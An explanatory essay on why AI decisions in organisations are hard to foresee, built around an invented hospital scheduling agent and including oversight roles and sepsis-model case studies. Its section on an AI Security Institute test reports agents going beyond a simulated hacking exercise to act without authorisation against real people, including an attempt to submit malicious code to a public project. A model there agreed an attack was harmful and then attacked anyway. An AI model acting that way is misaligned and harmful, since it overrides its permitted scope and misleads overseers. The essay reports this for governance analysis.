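# Limited foreseeability of AI decisions in socio-technical systems, and how governance can respond

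## AI systems that decide inside organisations

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in decisions that their staff used to make alone. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, insurers to set prices, public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation, and hospitals to decide the order of surgeries. Some of these decisions surprise everyone responsible for them, including the engineers. Lawyers and researchers discuss this as a problem of foreseeability, which roughly means whether a given person could have anticipated an event with reasonable effort. Foreseeability is limited when people can anticipate the kinds of failure, and perhaps how often they will happen, but not the particular decision or its effects. What a person could have anticipated depends a good deal on how the system works, who built it and who was monitoring it.

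### Models, systems and agents

A model is the component of an AI system that turns an input into an output. Engineers usually produce one by training, which means running a learning algorithm over past data to find patterns in it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for organisations from Australia's Gradient Institute, uses the example of a bank to distinguish the model from the system. The bank has records of which customers repaid their loans. The algorithm learns which spending patterns went with repayment, and the resulting model takes a new applicant's history and returns a probability that she will repay. The AI system is the whole apparatus that combines this probability with other considerations and turns it into a decision to approve or refuse the loan.

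The same model output can lead to different decisions, depending on the threshold the organisation sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 93% chance of repaying. She gets the loan if the bank lends at 90% and above, but not if a manager has raised the threshold to 95%.

European law defines AI systems in a similar way. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes an AI system as one that works out from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions, and that may adapt after deployment. The article separately defines general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a familiar example.

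An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through tools, meaning other software it can operate, such as a calendar, a patient database or a payment service. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as language models with some additions. Unlike the bank's repayment model, an agent works out its own means and revises them as new information comes in, can use information tools and recruit other AI systems as assistants, and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by starting a transaction.

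*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on American negligence law, grades agency on a scale from 0 to 4 borrowed from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. Software at level 0 only processes what people give it. At level 1 it picks between fixed paths, and at level 2 it chooses which tools to call. At level 3 people define the objective and the agent determines how and when to act. A level 4 agent also sets the objective, and it writes and runs its own code. The commercial products that Abungu lists, including Microsoft's Copilot Studio agents, are all level 3, and Abungu knew of no publicly released level 4 agent in early 2026. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is unclear, because the article also counts running code among the ordinary capabilities of agents.

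### A hospital's scheduling agent

Abungu's article opens with a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating theatres. The agent wrongly lowers the priority of a critical cardiac patient, and the patient dies. The following adaptation of that case is invented, and its figures are illustrative. A large hospital uses an agent to assign its operating theatres. The agent reads the waiting list, the surgeons' rotas and the number of free intensive-care beds. It gives each patient a theatre and a time, reschedules patients when an earlier operation overruns, and notifies the wards. If each time it schedules or reschedules a patient counts as one decision, the agent makes 1,000 a day, or about one every 86 seconds around the clock.

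Most decisions an AI agent makes when scheduling operations are minor, such as whether a knee operation starts at ten or half past. But it could use the same tools to move an urgent cardiac patient from this morning to tomorrow.

### Three roles in a decision

A system can take part in a decision by advising a person, by deciding subject to a person's approval, or by acting alone. If the hospital's agent advises, it suggests a schedule and the theatre manager draws up the real one. If it decides subject to approval, it prepares each change, which takes effect when the manager accepts it. If it acts alone, it moves the patient's slot at once and people find out afterwards.

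Formally, a person remains the decision-maker in both of the more cautious arrangements. Reed and colleagues accept that regulatory responsibility does not shift when a system only gives advice, but they see a clear risk that people will at some point stop exercising judgement and rubber-stamp what the system suggests. This is likely in the hospital, where a manager who gave each of the 1,000 daily changes two minutes' thought would need more than 33 hours a day. Unless several people share the work, the manager can do little more than click to approve each change.

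Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, distinguish three roles for the human overseer. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in decisions and can correct them as they are made. A human "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. A human "in command" keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives, even when it runs by itself. They propose having a human in the loop where the risk is medium or high and on the loop where it is low. One of their test cases is automated patient scheduling. They concede that review takes time, which an emergency may not allow.

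This is difficult to apply to the hospital because the agent's decisions carry different levels of risk. It handles the knee operation and the cardiac patient within minutes of each other. Assigning a role to each type of decision makes more sense than assigning one to the whole system, but a person or a rule must then recognise the dangerous type when it comes up. The hospital has not tried this in the basic version of the example, where the agent acts alone on every decision and a duty theatre manager supervises from on the loop.

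### How far organisations have handed over decisions

Few organisations have gone as far as this imaginary hospital, and measuring how many have is surprisingly hard. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey of American firms, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those firms, 66% used it only to augment tasks, which suggests far more advice and assistance than delegation. However, the survey covers all types of AI and does not separate agents from the rest.

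Estimates of AI adoption depend on the survey method. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the Census Bureau's estimate of 18% with one of 78% from the Survey of Business Uncertainty for almost the same months. The higher estimate weights firms by number of employees, so large companies count for more. Weighting the Census Bureau's estimate the same way raises it only to 32%, so most of the gap comes from other differences between the surveys.

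Evidence on agents in particular is thinner and comes from interested parties. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published by the consultancy EY in December, reports a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Of their organisations, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents, and 41% let agents make or approve "material business decisions". On narrower questions, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. The leaders were describing their own organisations, and a yes may mean one agent in one department. The 41% therefore suggests that real delegation has begun in many large organisations, but it doesn't measure the share of decisions agents make.

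An older survey of British finance, run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in 2024, does separate the roles by type of use. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% could make a range of decisions on their own but needed people for the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, and most models worked in areas of low importance to the firm. These figures are two years old and may be out of date, but the regulators have a new survey under way, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

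### Goals and means

Reed and colleagues, following Erik Miehling and co-authors, distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Goal autonomy is the freedom to choose what to pursue, and on their account only the human user has it. The agent receives solution autonomy, which is the freedom to choose how to pursue that goal. For example, a hospital may tell its agent to keep the theatres busy and to treat urgent patients first. The agent may then swap two short operations, borrow a room from another department, or delay a patient whose file looks stable. Nobody at the hospital specified any of these moves in advance. Agents are useful because they can choose such moves themselves, which is also why, as Reed and colleagues put it, their actions can be unexpected.

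Reed and colleagues think that AI agents are not comparable to human schedulers, because agents do not reach decisions the way people do. Human schedulers also have solution autonomy, and organisations have always answered for their staff, but an agent may confuse correlation with causation or tolerate risks that its user would never accept, and it cannot give a reliable account of its reasons afterwards. An experienced human scheduler who saw a heart patient slipping down the list would probably make a phone call, whether or not the job description required it.

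The line between goal and solution is also less clear in practice than in the definition. "Keep the theatres busy" and "urgent patients first" will sometimes conflict, and the hospital has not said how many idle hours it would accept to keep a theatre free for an emergency. The agent has to strike some balance, and so decides part of the goal itself. An organisation that leaves its goal vague therefore gives the agent some goal autonomy without having decided to. Before agents were common, Caetano and colleagues observed that managers may not be used to stating objectives as precisely as AI requires, because their staff fill the gaps with common sense.

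### From provider to affected person

The hospital did not build its agent. Most AI reaches the organisation that uses it through a chain of firms. Under the AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model and supplies it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work. The affected person, at the end of the chain, bears the effects of a decision without having chosen or operated the system.

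Reed and colleagues describe the same chain in other words, and the overlap invites mistakes. Their "developer" is the Act's provider, their "user" is the Act's deployer, and their "recipient" is the affected person. They keep the word "deployer" for an intermediary that adapts somebody else's model to a specific use. Such a firm roughly matches what Article 3 calls a downstream provider, and it counts as a provider of the finished system. With the terms converted, and with the hospital filled in, the chain looks like this:

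| Party | In the hospital example | What it typically knows | What it typically controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | An AI company | The model's limits and known failure modes, but not how customers will use it | Training and general safeguards |
| Intermediary, provider of the finished system | A hospital-software firm | How it adapted the model to scheduling | Links to tools, default settings, updates |
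| Deployer | The hospital | Its own patients and routines, and what a failure would cost | The goal, local settings, staffing, the off switch |
| Affected person | The cardiac patient | His own symptoms | Almost nothing |

No single party has a complete picture, Reed and colleagues conclude, and they give reasons why the pieces do not simply travel down the chain. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A firm may have created a risk without being aware of it. Or the risk may lie in the combination of two components and show itself only once the deployer puts the system to work. Suppose that the model handles referral letters well, and that the scheduling software handles urgency codes well, but that a letter marked "urgent" and a code marked "routine" produce an order that neither firm ever tested. Neither the AI company nor the software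 firm has hidden anything from the hospital in that case. (How the law divides liability along such a chain is a separate matter.)

The power to override the agent is just as uneven. The duty theatre manager can reverse any single assignment or switch the agent off, after which the staff schedule by hand. A surgeon can raise a patient's urgency code, which the agent takes into account, but cannot edit the schedule. The hospital's executives can rewrite the agent's goal. The software firm can alter or withdraw its product but doesn't see individual cases in time to help, and the AI company is even further removed from individual patients. The patient can complain if he learns that an agent scheduled his operation.

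### Whose decision it is

A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and other machines it works with. The term is useful here because what people call "the AI's decision" is nearly always a product of the larger system.

Caetano and colleagues show this by tracing authority through a company. Without AI, the board sets strategy, management turns the strategy into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules to customers and use discretion where the rules are silent. With AI, developers translate management's objectives into a form that a machine can work on, and the machine derives its own rules from data and applies them. People are still involved, but they act earlier, choosing the objective, the data and the limits, usually long before any particular customer appears. The guide's remark that with an AI system "all discretion is lost" in dealing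 with customers is out of date, because although the organisation's own staff lose their discretion, an agent with solution autonomy has a great deal of it.

Several things could combine to make the cardiac patient wait until tomorrow. The model reads his referral letter and rates him as stable. The hospital's managers, under pressure over empty theatres, have raised the weight that the agent gives to keeping rooms in use. A clerk entered his urgency code on Friday, and nobody updated it when his condition worsened on Sunday. The ward has a procedure for questioning a surgeon's list but none for questioning the agent's, so the nurses assume that someone has checked it. Even with the same rating from the model, the patient would have had his operation on time if the weight had been different, the code had been updated or a nurse had questioned the list. The theatre manager could still put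 him back on this morning's list if she spots his name among several hundred changes before the theatre goes to another patient.

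## What it means for an AI decision to be foreseeable

A decision is foreseeable if a given person could have anticipated it, at a given time, with reasonable effort, under a given description of the event. Anyone who calls a decision unforeseeable should therefore be ready to specify the person, the time, the effort and the description. For example, when the cardiac patient's operation is postponed by a day, the theatre manager, the nurses and the software firm can all truthfully say that they did not foresee it. Whether they could have foreseen it is a separate question, and the answer is different for each of them.

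### The four parts of the definition

What people can foresee depends on what they know. The nurses knew on Sunday that the patient had got worse, but not that the agent relies on the urgency code in his record. The software firm knew how the agent uses codes but had never heard of the patient. Neither could have foreseen the delay alone, though a nurse and an engineer probably could have if they had talked for five minutes. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane's law article on AI harm, similarly distinguishes the public from the companies that create AI systems. People read each other fairly well because they share a biology, many experiences and often a culture, but they are misled when they read a human-sounding machine the same way. Rane thinks it is wrong to expect the public to foresee harmful AI actions. The companies could foresee a good deal more, given time and resources.

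Foreseeability also depends on the date. On Friday the patient's code was correct, and by Sunday evening someone on site knew enough to see that it was out of date. Knowledge also builds up across a field, so a failure that surprises every hospital one year may be in the supplier's manual the next. A fair judgement uses only the information available at the time, which is hard for anyone who knows the outcome.

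With unlimited effort, people could foresee far more than they do. A nurse can check one record in a minute, but no manager has time to think through all of the agent's daily decisions. What counts as reasonable presumably rises with the stakes. A hospital need not rehearse every knee operation, but it should probably rehearse what the agent does with emergencies. (Courts have their own test of what a reasonable person should foresee.)

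The hardest part of judging foreseeability is deciding how precisely to describe the event. Anyone who has worked in a hospital could foresee a patient coming to harm because of a scheduling error, but almost nobody could foresee that on Monday the agent would move a particular man to Tuesday because of a code that a clerk entered on Friday. People can therefore assign blame by choosing a broad description or avoid it by choosing a narrow one. A sensible compromise is to describe the event just precisely enough that somebody could have acted on it. "Out-of-date codes push urgent patients down the list" meets that standard, because a hospital that foresaw it could have told staff to recheck the codes every morning.

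### Predictable, explainable, controllable, foreseen

People often use "foreseeable" as if it meant one of these four words, but it can come apart from each of them.

A decision is predictable when some method can forecast the particular outcome. Engineers with a copy of a scheduling agent could in principle fix its random settings, run it on Monday's waiting list and learn what it would do. An operating theatre manager who has no copy can't foresee that decision, even though it is predictable. More often, people can foresee a type of error without being able to predict each instance. Any manager can foresee that the agent will sometimes rank an urgent patient too low, even if no method can predict which patient.

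Explanations usually come after the event. Once someone opens the log and finds Friday's code, they can explain the delay in one sentence, but that doesn't mean the manager could have foreseen it any more easily. By contrast, everyone foresees that some self-driving cars will hit pedestrians, but Rane doubts that even the creators of a car's AI could establish exactly what caused a given crash.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) treats foreseeability and control as distinct problems. One of his examples is automated share trading, where a trader may foresee what sort of trade is coming but cannot intervene because trades happen on a scale of nanoseconds. The theatre manager, by contrast, cannot foresee the agent's choices but can reverse them if she notices in time.

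Finally, whether anyone foresaw an event depends on what people actually thought. If nobody at the hospital asked what happens when a code goes out of date, the delay was unforeseen but still foreseeable. A nurse who dislikes computers may also foresee, by luck, a disaster that no reasonable effort would have revealed.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people can put a probability on each possible outcome, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss a further condition, in which people cannot list all the outcomes. They compare AI with new medicines. A regulator who worries that a drug may damage the liver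 knows what liver damage looks like, and mainly needs to find out how often it happens at a given dose. By contrast, nobody has yet described some of the harms that the most advanced AI systems could cause.

Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, arranges these conditions in a grid with two questions: how firm is people's knowledge of the probabilities, and how firm is their knowledge of the possible outcomes? With invented examples from the hospital, the grid looks like this:

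| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities firm | Risk: operations overrun, and years of records show how often | Ambiguity: the agent postpones knee operations at a known rate, but surgeons and managers disagree about whether a two-week delay counts as harm |
| Probabilities not firm | Uncertainty: a software update may change how the agent ranks emergencies, and nobody has figures | Ignorance: a failure that nobody has thought of |

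The entry for ignorance has to stay vague, because once someone describes a failure, it becomes a case of uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues build a mathematical model on this shift from ignorance to uncertainty. They sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios to shrink the unimagined group.

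"Deep uncertainty" describes situations in which people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) argues that certain AI technologies present deep uncertainty and that "risk" is the wrong word for it. That may be right for some of them, but a decision can be impossible to foresee even without deep uncertainty. For example, a casino knows the odds at its roulette tables precisely but cannot predict the next number.

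### What nobody could know and what nobody checked

Some facts that affect an AI's decisions are unknowable in advance. At eight on Monday morning, nobody can know that a routine operation will run into trouble at ten and force the agent to rearrange the day. Scherer similarly argues that the behaviour of systems that keep learning after release depends partly on what they encounter, which even a careful designer can neither control nor predict.

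Other facts take work to find out. Suppose the hospital wants to know, before it switches the agent on, how often the agent will make a serious error. Staff can run the agent on last year's waiting lists and have a clinician review a sample of the results. If the true rate is one error in 1,000 decisions, and errors fall at random through the sample, a review of 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of finding none. The clinician would have to review about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours. A large hospital can spare that time, but a precise estimate, or a separate one for cardiac emergencies, would take much longer.

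Some facts also go unknown because someone chooses not to find them out. Rane asks whether creators did their due diligence or were "willfully blind", and the paradox in the article's title is that the parties best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. A firm that tests its product and finds a fault has to fix it, disclose it or conceal it. If the firm never runs the test, it can say that the failure came as a surprise. Outsiders cannot easily establish how often companies do this, because there is no record of a test that nobody ran.

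The patient cannot tell which of these limits explains his delay, and an investigator may struggle to, but the answer affects how much blame is deserved. A hospital that skipped 100 hours of review has a weaker excuse than one that missed something nobody could have known. A firm that avoided a test because it feared the result has an even weaker excuse.

### One error a day

Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the agent's 1,000 daily decisions has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error. The expected number of serious errors is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day. The chance that a single decision is free of serious error is 0.999, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are free of it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one serious error in a day is therefore:

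1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The manager should expect about 30 serious errors in a 30-day month, and fewer than 19 or more than 41 would be unusual. She can foresee the rate rather well, but she knows only that any particular decision is 99.9% likely to be fine. Limited foreseeability often means knowing the error rate without being able to tell which decisions will be wrong.

The 63% figure, unlike the average of one error a day, depends on the errors being independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Suppose instead that errors come in batches. A faulty data feed causes 20 errors on one day in 20, at random, and there are none on other days. The average is still one a day, but the chance of any error on a given day falls from 63% to 5%. The hospital might go weeks without errors, conclude that the agent was safe, and then find 20 patients in the wrong place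 on the same morning.

In the calculation, every decision also has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that all the errors fall among ten emergency cases a day, each with a 10% chance of error. The average is still one error a day, and if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%, close to the earlier figure. But the manager now knows which cases to check, and checking all ten takes her 20 minutes, at two minutes each. An error rate is much more useful to her when it is broken down by type of case, which takes work that a hospital may not have done.

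### C-Path

Scherer illustrates unforeseen AI results with C-Path, a machine-learning program for cancer pathology. Pathologists suspected that studying the stroma (the supportive tissue around a tumour) alongside the tumour cells might help them judge a patient's prognosis. In a large study of breast cancer, C-Path's analysis showed that the stroma was a better guide to prognosis than the cancer cells were. Scherer describes this as contrary to common sense and prevailing medical thought.

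A pathologist who already suspected that the stroma mattered could have foreseen that it would be useful. But it seems nobody could have foreseen that it would be more useful than the tumour itself without doing the study. The programmers may have been as surprised as anyone. Still, people build such programs partly to find what experts have missed, and Scherer concludes that designers may intend a system to be capable of unforeseen acts without intending any specific one. He quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who makes the similar point that with any new technology some injury at some point is foreseeable, but how and when it happens may not be.

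C-Path is an easy test of the definition because the surprise was welcome and came in a research study, where there was time to check it. In 2016, Scherer could still observe that such surprises stayed within narrow bounds, since a chess program can make a strange move but can't do anything other than play chess.

### The AI Security Institute's test

An agent with open access to the internet has no such bounds. *Incident Report* (2026), published in August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted without authorisation against real people and organisations, for a total of 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but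 a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

The testers deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents internet access to download tools and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, which makes one of the models involved, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them explicitly what they could and could not do with the internet.

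AISI writes that it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. So at least part of the surprise was avoidable with extra effort. Specialists in testing dangerous capabilities could probably have foreseen in July 2026 that a persistent agent with a very hard task and open internet access might stray outside the test. It is much less likely that they could have foreseen which project it would target.

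Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. A standard calculation that treats the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14% for the underlying rate. The true range is wider because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity.

The average also hides large differences between models. By subtraction from AISI's figures, Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for 9 of the 10 runs, out of the 43 it took part in (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 1 run in 35 (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs between them, but even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

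Anthropic later replayed the test from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. How the event is described therefore changes its probability as well as the verdict on whether it was foreseeable. The probability is 8% for a run of this test, 21% for a run with Mythos 5, and 83% for Mythos 5 once it has reached that point, though the comparison is rough because the 83% counts only one type of action.

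A person who repeated the test with the same models and settings should therefore expect several such runs in every hundred and prepare for them. The 8% cannot be used as an estimate for a bank or hospital that runs a different agent on an ordinary task with its filters on. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The bank or hospital can conclude from the test that this kind of behaviour is possible, but it needs other evidence to estimate how often it would happen.

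### How well people predict a model's failures

Experience with a system may not teach people to foresee where it fails. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants a question that a person or a language model had answered rightly or wrongly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. From about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in consistent ways, but that the models did not fail where people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could even do worse on the questions that people chose to give them. The models in that study are long out of date, but the mechanism may still apply, because people trust a better model on a wider range of questions, including some where it is unreliable.

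Seeing a model's reasons does not necessarily help people judge whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had participants read models' answers with explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy.

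Another approach is to ask the system about its own conduct. AISI tried something close to this with Mythos 5 in a follow-up to its test, published in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model would agree that an attack on its target was harmful and then attack anyway. Researchers also told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. A supervisor who relied on the model's answers would have wrongly expected it not to attack. This is one model in an extreme setting, but it suggests that repeated trials such as Anthropic's replays, which at least produced a number, are a better guide than interviews.

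### The objection that somebody predicted it

A sceptic could reply that hardly any of these events were unforeseen. AISI describes the deception in its test as a kind that had until recently been largely theoretical, so the theory already existed. Pathologists already had suspicions about the stroma. Scherer himself wrote in 2016 that unforeseeable AI behaviour was all but certain to become more common. On this view, somebody predicted nearly every AI harm, and the claim that nobody could have foreseen it is nearly always an excuse.

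A published warning about a kind of harm usually means that an organisation could have learned of it by reading, so a plea of total surprise should carry little weight. But successful predictions are easy to pick out after the event. People have also predicted many AI harms that have not happened, and a hospital with 100 hours for review cannot tell from a list of 500 possible failures which ones to prioritise. The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A researcher's article about agents and out-of-date records does little to help a theatre manager if neither she nor the software firm has heard of it.

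Suppose it does reach her and she believes it. She can now foresee that out-of-date codes will sometimes push urgent patients down the list, and with some effort she can estimate how often, though she still can't tell which patient it will be. She knows enough to have the codes rechecked every morning, and if she does nothing, she can hardly call the next such delay unforeseeable.

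## Why AI systems and their surroundings produce unforeseen decisions

A hospital's scheduling agent can surprise staff for many reasons, such as an out-of-date urgency code. Other causes lie inside the model, in the hospital's routines, or in how the agent, its users and other machines react to one another. Engineers can find some faults by testing the model alone, but not those that appear only once nurses, patients or other software respond to what the agent does.

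### Inside the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Most products pick partly at random, so the same waiting list can produce a different schedule on a second run. Engineers can switch off the random choice, but tiny rounding differences in the calculation can still change which token is picked when two have nearly equal probabilities. One different word early in an agent's plan can change the rest of the plan.

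Suppose the agent postpones the cardiac patient in 5% of runs on a particular waiting list. A tester who runs the list once will probably see nothing wrong. If she runs it ten times, she still has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing the postponement. To estimate the 5% rate, she would have to run the list several hundred times.

Inputs that differ from the training data can also lead to surprises. Training adjusts a model until it does well on a set of examples, and it usually does well on similar cases too, but training gives no assurance about cases unlike any of those examples. A model trained only on adult patients to predict how long operations take will still produce a figure for a newborn, with no sign that the case is different. The hospital may not notice the problem until a children's ward across town closes and sends its patients over.

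An agent is even harder to anticipate because it chooses the steps towards its goal. If it takes ten steps and has five options at each, it can follow 5^10, or nearly 10 million, different routes. Most of these differ trivially, so the figure exaggerates the difficulty, but a tester still has to guess which differences matter. Reed and colleagues describe some that do, such as when an agent recruits other AI systems that are untrustworthy, puts its user's aims ahead of customers' interests, or escapes constraints that stand between it and its goal. In the hospital, an agent told to keep the theatres busy might start marking patients as ready for surgery before the anaesthetist has seen them, because this fills slots sooner.

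### Forecasting loss and forecasting abilities

Developers can accurately forecast a new language model's training loss, which is a score for how badly the model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and model size. The curve is roughly a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about the same percentage. Developers can therefore train several small models, fit the curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before they pay to train it.

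Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, contrasted this regularity with the models' specific capabilities, inputs and outputs, which they considered unpredictable. They argued that predictable overall progress encourages firms to develop models quickly, even though the unpredictable details make it difficult to anticipate what will happen when people use them. The models they had in mind, such as GPT-3, have since been superseded, but Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, still described specific capabilities as highly unpredictable.

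Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, most of them about ordinary grammar and common facts, so a change in one narrow skill hardly affects it. A model could learn to add three-digit numbers without any visible bend in the loss curve.

Another part is the way people score abilities. Suppose that a task takes ten steps, that a single mistake ruins it, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing the task is then the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself ten times:

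| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model can improve steadily at the individual steps of a task while its success rate on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then jumps. Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly can therefore be foreseen with the right measurements. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that several such abilities follow a smooth curve that can be forecast from the results of smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why forecasts still often fail. The score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how much probability the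 model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, which is hard to forecast.

Experts' more informal forecasts have sometimes been inaccurate. The mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25% of the problems, whereas earlier models had solved 2%.

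One mathematician's mistake doesn't prove that every method would have failed, and progress on a mathematics test may be easier to extrapolate than he supposed. The AI Security Institute was surprised in 2026 when agents in its test acted against real people, which is stronger evidence for unpredictability. Developers can extrapolate an ability only if they have thought to measure it, and most benchmarks don't test whether a model can trick a stranger into accepting malicious code. The hospital faces the same difficulty when the software firm replaces the agent's model with a newer one. A lower loss is good evidence that the new model is better on average, but it doesn't show whether the agent has found new ways to free a slot.

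### The Epic Sepsis Model

A tool can also surprise an organisation by performing differently there than it did for its developer. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It is much simpler than a language model, using a statistical formula to calculate a sepsis risk score from data in a patient's record.

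In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on past records of 27,697 adults, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model scored 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

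Epic disputed the study, and the disagreement was over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors grants that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would not have known that the figure depended on how Epic identified sepsis.

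The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One probable reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well on old records by relying on this sign of suspicion but give doctors little warning in practice.

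Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced in live use. It beat the first version on every measure at every site, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at each that would flag 60% of sepsis cases:

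| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but nowhere else. Wong and colleagues think differences between patients explain much of the variation. Michigan and Oregon contributed data only from specialist centres with more complicated cases, and sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival. The last row of the table is due to a limit in the model, which cannot give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a blood count.

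The newer study makes the first version's failures look less like an inherent limit of sepsis prediction. It also confirms that one hospital cannot assume it will get the same results as another, even with a much better model that has been adjusted locally. A hospital can avoid this surprise by testing the model on its own records, though that takes resources.

### Drift and misplaced reliance

A hospital's AI system can also drift, meaning that its inputs, behaviour or setting change over time in a way that makes earlier test results unreliable. The inputs change if a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department and the scheduling agent starts to handle sicker patients. The setting changes if surgeons learn that the agent prioritises patients with high urgency codes and begin to code more of their patients as urgent. A high code is then weaker evidence of urgency than it was when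 the hospital tested the agent.

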